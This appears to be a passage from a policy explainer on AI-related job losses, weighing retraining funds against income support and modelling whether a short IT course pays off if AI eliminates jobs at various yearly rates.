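If employers won't pay for general training, governments and charities can. Garicano's essay describes a Singaporean scheme that refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. Boak reports that in the United States, RAISE US plans to work mainly with states and large employers rather than the federal government. Its starting fund of more than $500 million would pay for about 62,500 places on a course like Per Scholas's, which costs $8,000. If Dixon's 3% figure is right for a workforce of roughly 160 million, nearly five million Americans have lost a job to AI since 2023, and the fund would come to about $100 for each of them.

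The main argument for spending on training is that displaced workers' biggest loss is lower pay in later jobs, which a few months of benefits can't make up for. The argument for income support is that it doesn't require anyone to guess which jobs will last. It also helps people for whom a course makes little sense, such as an agent two years from retirement.

*(404) Job Not Found* (Oduro and Akanegbu, 2026) describes workers who take online courses and bootcamps to get into AI work and end up in short-term, badly paid jobs. Others want to learn but can't fit study around what they have to do to get by. The paper concludes that spending on skills is most valuable alongside efforts to improve people's wider circumstances.

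Policy researchers disagree about how much to do before the effects of AI are clearer. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* predicts uneven effects and favours targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping ones. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that policymakers should help workers now despite the uncertainty. Income support that starts when someone loses a job suits both positions, since it costs little if few people lose their jobs.

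### How long will a new skill last?

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that "whole classes of jobs" may disappear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that the spread of information technology eventually brought more jobs and higher wages, and their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), says they do not know whether the gap will grow, level off or reverse.

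The table shows what such forecasts could mean for someone who takes a 15-week course now. It uses the earlier figures of $5,880 a year in extra pay and a combined $18,500 for the course and lost wages. It assumes that the worker gets the job, and that the extra pay ends after ten years, or sooner if AI takes over the job.

| Chance each year that the job disappears | Expected extra pay over ten years | Left after costs |
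|---|---|---|
| 5% | $47,200 | $28,700 |
| 13% (half gone in five years) | $34,100 | $15,600 |
| 30% | $19,000 | $500 |
| 50% | $11,700 | −$6,800 |

So even if Amodei is right, the course could pay off for people who get hired. But employers in exposed occupations have so far cut hiring before cutting existing jobs. If only half of the people who took the course found IT work, the average extra pay in the second row would fall to about $17,000, less than the course costs.

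Very rapid progress strengthens the case for cheap, short training. If a tutor could teach the same skills in the evenings for $2,000 while the agent kept a paid job, the agent would gain financially on average, even in the last row. Nobody has shown that a tutor can do this. With slower progress, a long apprenticeship in electrical work or nursing becomes a safer investment, because the agent would have more years of higher pay to cover its cost.
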